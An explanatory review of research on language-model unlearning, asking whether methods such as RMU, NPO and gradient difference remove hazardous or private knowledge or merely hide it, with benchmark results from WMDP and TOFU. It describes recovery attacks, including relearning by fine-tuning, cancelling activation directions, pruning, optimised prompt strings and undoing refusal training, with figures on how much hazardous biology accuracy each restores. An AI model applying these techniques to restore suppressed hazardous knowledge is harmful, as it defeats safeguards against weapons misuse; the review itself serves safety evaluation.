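# Does language model unlearning only hide knowledge? The counter-evidence and its limits

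## Unlearning in language models and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gains its knowledge by learning to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. That knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, called weights, so engineers can't look up a single fact and delete it. Instead, they train the model a little further to try to remove the unwanted knowledge, then test whether it is gone.

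Privacy was the original reason for unlearning in language models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their personal data, and a model that has memorised such data can repeat it to strangers. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would like models to stop answering questions about them. Copyright holders also object that models can reproduce passages of books from their training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the Harry Potter novels as an example.

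A newer worry is misuse, since a model trained on the virology literature might help someone build a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a further safeguard in *The WMDP Benchmark*, because a user who gets past the refusal still cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks.

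These purposes set very different standards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, requires only that the model stop producing the text in copyright cases, but for hazardous knowledge it calls for a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. Hazardous knowledge is also harder to unlearn. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns identifiable records, whereas a dangerous ability can draw on many pieces of information that are harmless separately.

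In principle, removing the unwanted documents from the training data and retraining from scratch solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues define the retrained model as the ideal, but add that retraining is often intractable. It takes too much computation to repeat for every deletion request. Splitting the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model can reduce that computation, but Shankar and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive for large language models. Many people who adapt a model for their own use also had no say in its original training data.

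### One unlearning run

TOFU is a good small example because the experimenters control everything in it. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned Meta's freely downloadable Llama-2-7B model on all 4,000 pairs, meaning they trained it further on this small dataset. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from these pairs. In the largest version of the task, the model has to forget 20 authors. The 400 question-answer pairs about them form the forget set, the texts whose content the model should lose. The other 3,600 pairs form the retain set, which is used to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

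Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures the model's error. Here the loss on one pair is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token (roughly, each word fragment) of the correct answer. Write $L(S, w)$ for the average of that loss over a set $S$ when the weights are $w$. The gradient difference method then minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

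where $S_F$ is the forget set and $S_R$ the retain set. Because of the minus sign, reducing the total pushes the error on the forget set up while it keeps the error on the retain set down. For every forget example the training program also draws a random retain example, computes both losses and shifts the weights slightly. Maini and colleagues went through the forget set five times in batches of 32, which comes to only about sixty updates. They wanted the work to grow with the size of the forget set and not with the size of the original training data.

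Knowing when to stop training is hard because the error on the forget set has no upper limit, so the combined loss has no minimum where training would settle. Maini and colleagues fixed the number of passes, and some of their models were already writing gibberish after two. Training can also go too far without ruining the model. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for comparing methods, scored forgetting on TOFU on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient difference reached 0.97, but a model that had never seen the forgotten authors scored only 0.31. Answers much worse than those of a model that never saw the data are a sign that something was deleted, which is bad for privacy.

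Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used a more explicit rule when they compared eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during each run and kept the one with the best "unlearning score". The score subtracts the drop in general performance from the drop in accuracy on hazardous questions, then divides the result by the original model's advantage over guessing, so a perfect score is 1. For the circuit breaker method, described below, accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and general performance by about 0.01. The original advantage was 0.45, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. Gradient difference lowered accuracy slightly further, to 0.25, but scored only 0.17 because the model had largely lost the ability to hold a conversation.

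That score does not measure resistance to attack. It is used to pick the version that looks best before anyone has tried to recover the knowledge, and a version from a different stopping point might have resisted attack better or worse.

### Methods that recur in the debate

Gradient difference is the crudest of the common methods. Its forget term is plain gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse, and its retain term is meant to limit the damage to general performance. Later implementations put an adjustable weight on each term.

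Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, was Zhang and colleagues' answer to what they named catastrophic collapse. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength on examples that the model already gets wrong, and the weights run away. NPO instead looks at the ratio $r$ between the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer and the probability that the original model gave it, and minimises the average of

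$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

over the forget set, usually with a retain loss added. At the start $r$ is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With the setting $\beta$ at 0.5, by the time $r$ has fallen to a hundredth the push is down to about 18% of that strength. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent.

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which alters a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. On forget-set text, training pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, scaled up so far that later layers process it poorly. On retain-set text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model, and it changes only three layers in total. Li and colleagues remarked that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than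 it unlearns it.

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, are a closely related method. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) drops the random target and instead trains the model until its activations on unwanted text are orthogonal to the original model's activations on the same text, so the two share no direction. Training starts with rerouting alone and ends with rerouting and retention weighted equally. Zou and colleagues designed the method to interrupt harmful answers in general, and Che and colleagues later applied it to biology knowledge.

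### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence on unlearning hazardous knowledge rests on one benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li and colleagues paid academics and technical consultants more than $200,000 to write its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions serve as a proxy because they cover neighbouring or preliminary knowledge and leave out the truly sensitive material. Li and colleagues ran their own unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity because they were unsure that unlearning chemistry was worth the loss of general ability.

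Each question has four options. The evaluation program compares the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest, rather than having the model write an answer. Random guessing gets 25% right on average, but a model that lacks the tested knowledge may not score exactly that. On a thousand questions, chance alone usually moves a guesser's score by up to about three points either way, and a model with no specific knowledge may still rule out an implausible option. Because the model only has to rank four letters, it can also get a normal-looking score even if it writes nonsense when generating text.

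Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, because they wanted unlearning to generalise from a sample of a field to the rest of it. They did not use the questions themselves in training. RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%.

A low score is weak evidence of unlearning if the whole model is broken, so researchers also track general performance. They usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Zephyr-7B lost only one point on it, from 58.1% to 57.1%, but this average hid sharp drops in virology and computer security, while college biology held up. Because MMLU only requires a model to pick answers, it can also miss damage to the model's ability to hold a conversation. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the gradient difference model fell from 0.64 to 0.52 on MMLU, but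 from 0.78 to 0.13 on MT-Bench, which grades written conversation.

Text loss helps to catch that kind of failure. It is the average negative log-probability per token, the same quantity used in training, measured on ordinary passages such as Wikipedia articles. If it rises after unlearning, the model has become worse at predicting normal language, regardless of its exam results.

### Who can try to get the knowledge back

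A recovery attack is any attempt to make an unlearned model show the knowledge again. An attacker's options depend mostly on their access to the model.

The user of a hosted chatbot can only send prompts and read replies. A customer of a programming interface (API) may also see the model's probabilities for the next token. Attacks at this level rephrase the question, wrap it in a story, or use software to search for a string of text that unlocks the answer. Li and colleagues ran such a search on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It got answers from the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500. This is encouraging, but two prompts are very few. The search also uses gradients, which an attacker can compute only with a copy of a model's weights, even though its output is just a prompt.

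Reading or changing a model's activations requires running the model on a machine that one controls. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance on RMU models. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) found that RMU mostly floods the activations with junk when hazardous topics come up. When they cancelled the direction of the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. The poor probe results therefore had not shown that the knowledge was gone.

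Changing the weights is the most powerful option. The main form is the relearning attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on text from the forget set or on unrelated text. An attacker can also prune weights or store them at lower precision, which may disturb whatever was suppressing the knowledge. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a closed one can do all of this. Customers of a fine-tuning service have partial access. They supply training data and the provider changes the weights, but they cannot see the weights or activations.

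Which results matter to a developer therefore depends on what access attackers have to the model. Li and colleagues recommended unlearning mainly to companies that keep their weights private. Relearning attacks matter to these companies chiefly if they sell fine-tuning or their weights are stolen. For a developer who publishes the weights, relearning is the obvious threat. Shankar and colleagues point out that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only prompt the model, which they think understates the danger in most real deployments.

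Two attackers with the same access can still differ in their attack budget, meaning the data, training steps and tuning available to them. With enough optimisation, an attacker can force a model to print a particular answer that it never learned, so a correct answer alone does not show that the knowledge survived unlearning. Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each attack to work across all questions at once, so that a higher score had to come from knowledge already in the model.

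In several influential studies, attacks of these kinds, especially relearning, have restored most of the lost performance. Many researchers, including Barez and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues, have concluded that current unlearning methods leave the information in the weights and only stop the model from normally expressing it. This conclusion can be called the obfuscation verdict. It may be true of unlearning in general, or it may depend on weak or poorly tuned methods, on the choice of attacks, and on treating partial removal as no removal.

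## Four meanings of "removed"

Researchers who write about unlearning use the word "removed" in at least four senses, and a model can satisfy one of them while failing another. It helps to give each a name:

- The output standard: the model no longer gives the knowledge when someone asks for it.
- The reference standard: the model's outputs match those of a never-trained reference, a comparable model that never saw the data.
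- The information standard: the weights carry no information about the fact, so nobody could extract it from them by any method.
- The attack standard: no attack within a stated budget brings the knowledge back.

The claim that unlearning only hides knowledge is about the information standard, but much of the evidence for and against it comes from tests of the other three standards.

### Judging a model by its outputs

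The output standard is the easiest to test and to satisfy. A filter that blocks certain replies is enough. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this suppression and argues that it cannot replace the removal of training data, which matters if a law demands deletion. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) discusses one example, ECO, which runs a separate classifier on each prompt and adds noise to the input when the prompt touches a forbidden topic. ECO had excellent scores on WMDP, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so Łucki and colleagues did not count it as unlearning.

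The reference standard compares an unlearned model with one that never learned the information. A model can fail this standard by forgetting too much, as happened with gradient difference on TOFU. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught small models the birth cities of fictional people and then had them unlearn some of those people. In GPT-2 Small, the right city had an average log-probability of −9 in a model that never learned these people, and between −28 and −46 in the unlearned versions. General damage to the model explains only part of the drop. The unlearned models rarely gave the right city, so they met the output standard but not the reference standard. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, warned that this kind of forgetting can make the forgotten item more noticeable, which they called a "Streisand effect".

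It is hard to check whether an unlearned model matches one that never trained on the facts. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found that the result depends on which wordings are tested. Some unlearned models looked adequate on the wordings that appeared in training. On reworded versions of the same facts, their loss was 2.82 nats lower than a never-trained model's (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of the loss), so they still had some of the knowledge. The reference models also vary. When Yang and Yeung retrained them, chance variation alone shifted the loss on nine facts in ten by up to 0.93 nats.

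Even a model that perfectly matches one retrained without the data may still output the removed information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, if a user supplies a few details about a person, the model might correctly infer something about that person's health from data on similar people.

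### Information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state the information standard precisely. Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. It began in 1948, but imagine a second world where it began in 1949 and every document says so. Developers in both worlds train a model and then make it unlearn the date. The two sets of weights will differ because training involves chance, but if unlearning removed the date, they should not differ in any way that depends on the answer. Someone who received one set of weights, without knowing which world it came from, could do no better than a coin toss at guessing the date.

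Write $\theta$ for the weights after training, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the answer. Deeb and Roger's condition for full removal is $I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights, and $H(Y \mid U(\theta))$ is the uncertainty left after the best possible study of them. If the two years are equally likely, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The weights carry that whole bit if the year can always be determined from them. If the best guess from the weights is right 75% of the time for either year, they carry about 0.19 bits, and at 90% they carry about 0.53 bits.

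Golatkar and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers, proved a bound that connects this to the reference standard. Let $f$ be any way of reading a model, $P_U$ the distribution of what it gives across unlearned models, and $P_R$ the distribution across models that never saw the data. Then

$$I(Y; f) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_U \,\|\, P_R)\right]$$

where KL is a measure of the gap between two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. The average runs over possible forget sets. If $f$ is a set of answers to prompts, a gap of zero means that those answers reveal nothing, which leaves the rest of the model unexamined. If $f$ is the complete weights, a gap of zero means that no reading of them can reveal anything. So matching outputs is much weaker than matching weights.

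Deeb and Roger limit their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A rough sense of history is enough to infer that the WHO is not a million years old, so a model can get this right without having stored the founding date. Golatkar and colleagues instead count only the information that the weights give beyond what anyone could infer from the retained data.

Mutual information is also impractical to measure, because it is defined over many possible worlds and training runs, while a tester has only one model. Measuring it directly could mean training thousands of language models, half of them with a different founding year for the WHO. Deeb and Roger instead use accuracy as a stand-in, in a held-out relearning test that fine-tunes the model on some forgotten facts and then tests it on independent ones. High accuracy shows that the information was still there, but low accuracy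 only makes its absence likely, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model.

Other stand-ins can give conflicting results. Kaleem froze the lower layers of some models and let unlearning change only the upper ones, so the models certainly still held the facts. Their answers were almost indistinguishable from those of a model never taught the facts, but linear probes and relearning both revealed the difference. Kaleem then ran the same tests on versions of Qwen3-0.6B unlearned with NPO and RMU. Probes found no more than in a never-taught model, yet after fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, the unlearned models improved more on the other half than a never-taught model did. The difference was modest for NPO and large for RMU. These are tiny models with one simple fact per person, but the results add to Arditi and Chughtai's evidence against relying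 on probes.

### Surviving an attack

Łucki and colleagues use a stricter test than asking the model questions. They consider unlearning for safety to have failed if any attack recovers significant accuracy without supplying the knowledge. The attacker may leave the weights alone or change them using data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. This limits what the attacker can teach the model, but not how much effort the attacker can spend. A successful attack is therefore evidence that the unlearning did not meet the information standard, because the attack supplied little or none of the knowledge it recovered. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a different attack might work. People could also disagree about whether a small recovery is "significant".

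Unlike the other standards, the attack standard depends on the attacker's budget. If the budget allows training on the forgotten facts themselves, even a model that never knew them will eventually learn them, so the only sensible measure is how much effort that takes. This is called tamper resistance, and removing information does not guarantee it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with zero information that recovers in one training step. The attack standard may be the one that matters to a developer. Deeb and Roger concede that safety might only require making information hard enough to reach, though they consider removal a safer goal because resistance to attack is easy to overestimate.

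### Removing a fact or burying it

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define removal differently. They describe a model's knowledge as a network of links, such as one from a historian to his birthplace. Unlearning should cut the link. Obfuscation, as they define it, leaves the link in place and adds others to false or distracting answers, so a well-chosen question may still elicit the original answer. Their definition is narrower than the one used in the verdict, which also covers methods that add no false content.

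Their formal criterion is that, after unlearning, the model's entropy over possible answers, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, should be about the same as if the fact had never been in its training data. This is a loose version of the reference standard, since two models can be equally uncertain and still favour different answers. They also treat a refusal, such as a reply that the model has no information, as a sign of success.

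Sun and colleagues tested this on people with Wikipedia articles, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. The resulting model mostly gave wrong answers to open questions about the target and answered yes to every yes-or-no question, whether or not yes was correct. On five-option multiple-choice questions, it still got 37% right, compared with 74% for the original model and 20% for guessing. The training had made the facts harder to retrieve with open questions, but multiple-choice questions could still partly retrieve them.

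Their own method, DF-MCQ, works on multiple-choice questions about the target, which a language model writes. For each question it trains the model to give every option the same probability. With $C$ options, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log C - H(P)$$

so lowering it is the same as raising the entropy $H(P)$ of the model's answer. A second loss keeps the model's answers about other people close to the original. Nobody has to tell the method which option is correct.

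After DF-MCQ, the model refused 93% of open questions about the targets and scored 19% on the multiple-choice test, with entropy at the maximum for five options. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method achieves true unlearning, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so the refusals are partly a product of tuning. The multiple-choice test measures nearly the same quantity that the training maximised, although on different questions. When they required a yes or no, the model answered yes to 78% of true statements and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. That gap could reflect surviving knowledge, guesses from names that hint at a nationality, or chance, since there were only 23 true statements. They also tested only with prompts, which gives little evidence about what an attacker with the weights could recover. Sun and colleagues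 see no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, and suggest that enough distracting answers would amount to removal.

### Four models, four verdicts

Four hypothetical models make the standards easier to compare. The first refuses to give the WHO's founding year. Developers have trained the second to give the wrong year, 1949. In the third, unlearning has scrambled the stored year, but the model can still infer the late 1940s from other post-war history. The fourth was trained on 100 unrelated facts, and unlearning erased 50 of them but only hid the rest. For the attack standard, the budget here allows any amount of fine-tuning on text that does not contain the forgotten facts.

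| Model | Output | Reference | Information | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Passes | Fails, unless the refusal imitates ignorance | Fails | Fails |
| Taught a wrong answer | Passes | Fails | Usually fails | Depends on whether the old trace survives |
| Garbled but guessable | Fails when the guess is right | Passes | Passes, if guessable content does not count | Passes, if a never-trained model guesses as well |
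| Lost half, hides half | Passes | Fails, unless the hiding imitates ignorance | Fails | Fails, but only half comes back |

The refusing model is the familiar result of safety training. Łucki and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to refuse biology questions from WMDP, and its accuracy on them fell from 64% to 28%, about as low as unlearning brought it. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which contained none of the tested knowledge, raised accuracy to 57%.

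Under the information standard, teaching a model a wrong answer can leave information about the right one in its weights, even if training has destroyed all of the original memory. When only two years are possible, anyone who knows that the developers chose the false one can work out the true one from the model's reply. A method that ignores the right answer, as DF-MCQ does, avoids adding this information, though it may still leave the old memory behind.

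The output standard is too strict for the garbled model. The model sometimes gives the right year, but so would a model that had never seen it, and further unlearning could stop these correct guesses only by damaging the model's general knowledge of history. An attack that improves its guessing would look like recovery unless the tester ran the same attack on a reference model that had never seen the year.

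The model that lost half its list matters most for the obfuscation verdict. Suppose each fact has two equally likely answers, so the original model held 100 bits about the list and the unlearned one holds 50. Before an attack, the unlearned model scores 50%, the same as guessing. A perfect attack recovers the 50 hidden facts, and guessing gets about 25 of the other 50 right, so the score rises to about 75%. The unlearning fails Łucki and colleagues' test, and it also fails Deeb and Roger's condition because 50 bits is more than zero. A model that merely hid all 100 facts would also fail both, although an attack would bring its score back to 100%.

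This happens because Deeb and Roger's condition is all-or-nothing, while mutual information can fall partway. Showing that some information remains rules out complete removal, but not partial removal. Deeb and Roger themselves conclude that the methods they tested removed "a small ratio of information". Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also try to estimate how much information unlearning erased and how much it left, but they measure information about whether a text belonged to the forget set, not whether the model still knows the facts in it.

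## The argument that unlearning only hides knowledge

A successful recovery attack is evidence about one model. Getting from such attacks to the obfuscation verdict takes five premises:

1. Attacks restore most of the performance that unlearning took away.
2. The attacks did not teach the model the answers it then gave.
3. The methods that researchers attacked represent unlearning in general.
4. Researchers applied those methods about as well as anyone can.
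5. What came back is nearly everything the model originally knew.

If all five hold, current unlearning methods only obfuscate knowledge.

Premises 1 and 2 together show that the attacked models fail the information standard. Extending this result to other models requires premises 3 and 4, because a poor method, or a good one with bad settings, could leave behind knowledge that better unlearning would have removed. Premise 5 supports the word "only", since some information could survive even if unlearning removed the rest.

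### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed their held-out relearning test so that the attack could not teach the answers. They assembled sets of 785 facts that reveal very little about each other, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They unlearned all 785, let the attacker fine-tune the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. An improvement on those 157 facts therefore suggests that the knowledge survived unlearning.

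Three of their datasets cover knowledge from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subject areas with little overlap, and a trimmed version of WMDP. The main model was Llama 3 8B. They unlearned with gradient difference, RMU, and a method they call random incorrect answer (RIA), which trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as fact. Unlearning should remove a fact however it is phrased, so they applied unlearning to plain sentences but attacked and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

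The attacker tried six learning rates, made up to six passes through the 628 facts with each, and kept the best result. Deeb and Roger then compared two accuracies on the 157 test facts:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three datasets. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. RIA had also lowered accuracy less than the other two methods, so its high recovery rate is weaker evidence.

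Deeb and Roger also tested much stronger unlearning, in case the 5% limit had held it back. On the historical dates, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the dates. The attack often worked even when the unlearning used no retain loss. It also worked on the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published and on a model protected by RepNoise, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning, although RepNoise required a longer search for good attack settings.

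Their explanation is that unlearning mostly teaches the model a general habit of not producing a certain kind of fact, and that training on some of the facts breaks the habit for all of them (or repairs shared machinery that unlearning had damaged). If so, the attack might fail against a model that hides each fact separately. To test this, they built such a model using random names paired with random birth years. First they taught Llama 3 the birth years while freezing the upper half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze the lower half, which now had to contain the birth years, and unlearned some of them with gradient difference. The retain set was other people's birth years, so the model had to hide some birth years while still giving others.

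This took many attempts, but Deeb and Roger eventually got a model that scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. The attack quickly raised the 35% to 83%, without repeated attempts. So the test can detect quite selective hiding, though they are unsure how well this applies to hiding that arises naturally.

The paper also notes that the test takes a lot of compute, because every model needs a search over attack settings. The test also needs facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, which are hard to collect and for some purposes don't exist. If a developer wants a model to lose the ability to write code, any programming exercise the attacker trains it on will help it with the rest. The 88% figure is therefore evidence about separate facts, not about skills.

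### The invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger got a different result with their fourth dataset, which again used random names and birth years. They taught these to the model by fine-tuning, this time without freezing any layers. The attack recovered most of the birth years after RMU, but the recovery rate stayed below 35% after gradient difference and RIA.

A recovery rate below 35% means that these models got fewer than 35% of the questions right after the attack, since the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they kept the best of many runs. With 157 questions in each of two test groups, sampling error alone can move a score by up to 5.5 points. Judging by this attack, gradient difference and RIA left about as little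 information about the birthdays in the model as if it had never learned them.

The stress test makes this result harder to dismiss, because the attack did find knowledge of the same kind of birthdays when Deeb and Roger had hidden it on purpose. The claim that attacks restore most of the lost performance is false for two of their three methods on this dataset.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so further training can easily reverse it. Knowledge from the original training would then be much harder to remove. They warn that they tried only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and they recommend testing unlearning on knowledge from the original training, because fine-tuned facts may make a method look more robust than it is. The warning also applies to TOFU, because the model learns about its fictitious authors by fine-tuning too. But Deeb and Roger's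 explanation is a guess, and the birthdays also differ from the other datasets in being the only facts they could be sure were independent.

### Different attacks on the same knowledge

Łucki and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks on three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model from Li and colleagues, one they had unlearned themselves with NPO, and the one they had trained to refuse. They tested the models on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

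| Attack | What the attacker changes | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | Nothing | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| An optimised string before each question | The prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning a small share of the weights | The weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Cancelling directions in the activations | The activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
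| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | The weights | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Reading answers off the intermediate layers was the only attack that failed against RMU, which fits the poor probe results that Li and colleagues had reported. Cancelling directions in the activations restored all the lost accuracy without any training. To find those directions, Łucki and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the original, which many attackers would not have. Without the original, they still raised the RMU model's accuracy to between 52.5% and 54.6%.

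Five samples from the forget set restored nearly all of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only about half of what NPO had removed. Łucki and colleagues wrote that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". However, NPO lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Łucki and colleagues had also searched only a limited range of settings for NPO.

The gap between the two methods closed as the attacker used more data. Ten samples from the retain set brought RMU to 61.6% and NPO to 52.7%. With 1,000, both models and the model trained to refuse returned to the original level. This suggests that NPO had mainly made the knowledge slower to recover. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the gap was small even with five forget-set samples, which brought RMU to 41.7% and NPO to 40.0%. But the original model scored only 42.6% on those questions, so unlearning had less to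 remove and the results are noisier.

Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as safety training does. In their table, the NPO model looks similar to the model trained to refuse. Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so the similarity is some evidence against the view that NPO removed it.

### Relearning from loosely related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could restore unlearned knowledge using only harmless public information. They had GPT-4 write general background on the subjects of some WMDP questions, then remove any passage that answered a question. They fine-tuned unlearned models on this background and had the models answer 70 questions in their own words. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

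The original Zephyr-7B had an average grade of 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered the grade to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2. With NPO, the grade was 1.29 after unlearning and 4.97 after relearning. The three other methods in the main comparison had grades between 5.87 and 6.14 after relearning, so on average the models answered about as well as before unlearning.

Much of the drop, however, came from general damage. On the conversation test MT-Bench, the original model scored 7.33 and the unlearned versions scored between 1.1 and 4.88. After relearning, all of them scored at least 7.0. Fine-tuning had repaired both the models' ability to write and their answers about biology and cybersecurity. The good answers still suggest that the knowledge had survived, but unlearning that damages a model's ability to write is a poor example of what the best methods can do.

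Hu and colleagues also made Llama-2-7b-chat memorise passages from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the model's continuations and the book was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.03 after NPO. Fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the passages, raised the score to 0.72. One sentence that the model then reproduced word for word is about the letters Harry hopes to get from his friends, although the facts never mention these letters.

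A small experiment with lists of first names suggests how this can happen. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then unlearn them. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" again. The model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so raising the probability of one also raised the other. The attack seems to work best on strongly linked items, since weakly linked ones came back less often or not at all.

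Whether relearning restored most of the performance lost to RMU depends on how Hu and colleagues measured it. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but the grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers repeated the same token. When they first reset the layer that RMU had altered, relearning raised the grade for written answers to 4.84 but multiple-choice accuracy to only 40%.

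### Could the attacks have taught the answers?

If fine-tuning supplied the answers, a high score afterwards would not show whether unlearning had removed them. Fine-tuning on 628 facts cannot supply the other 157 if the facts are independent. But the facts may be less independent than they look, and a model may get better at guessing without knowing the answers, for example by learning how question writers phrase correct options.

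Running the same attack on a reference model never trained on the facts would test for both, but Deeb and Roger did this only for the birthdays. For the other three datasets, they relied on careful selection of questions. WMDP has many near-duplicates, so they used software that measures similarity in meaning to cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, then checked the closest remaining pairs by hand. That probably removed most of the overlap, but nobody knows what a model ignorant of these subjects would score after training on 628 of the 785 questions.

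In an early version of Deeb and Roger's paper, a few names in the birthday dataset mistakenly appeared twice with different birth years, and the attack recovered the birthdays after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced them, and the result reversed for gradient difference and RIA. They don't explain why a few duplicates made such a difference. Datasets of real-world facts could have subtler flaws that nobody has noticed.

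Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this objection most forcefully in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions they had written about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. Someone who ran the same fine-tuning attack on an unlearned model could easily mistake such an improvement for recovered knowledge.

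Models can sometimes guess the answers to open-ended questions about TOFU's authors too. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on TOFU without the forget set still gave correct information in a considerable share of its answers about the missing authors. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), adversarial prompts extracted TOFU facts from four kinds of unlearned model with average success rates between 72.8% and 84.3%, against 87.5% for the original. Some of those successes may be guesses that a model never trained on those facts would also get right, which weakens the small gap as evidence that unlearning only hides knowledge.

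Other TOFU questions are much harder to guess. Hu and colleagues counted a success only if the model produced the exact title of an invented book. A Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU produced none of the titles after they fine-tuned it on their relearning text, while the unlearned model recovered between 10% and 40% of them, depending on how long they trained it. In a similar check for Harry Potter, the facts about the characters did not help an ordinary Llama model reproduce the book. They report no such check for WMDP, where it would have been most useful because GPT-4 was given the test questions when it wrote the background text.

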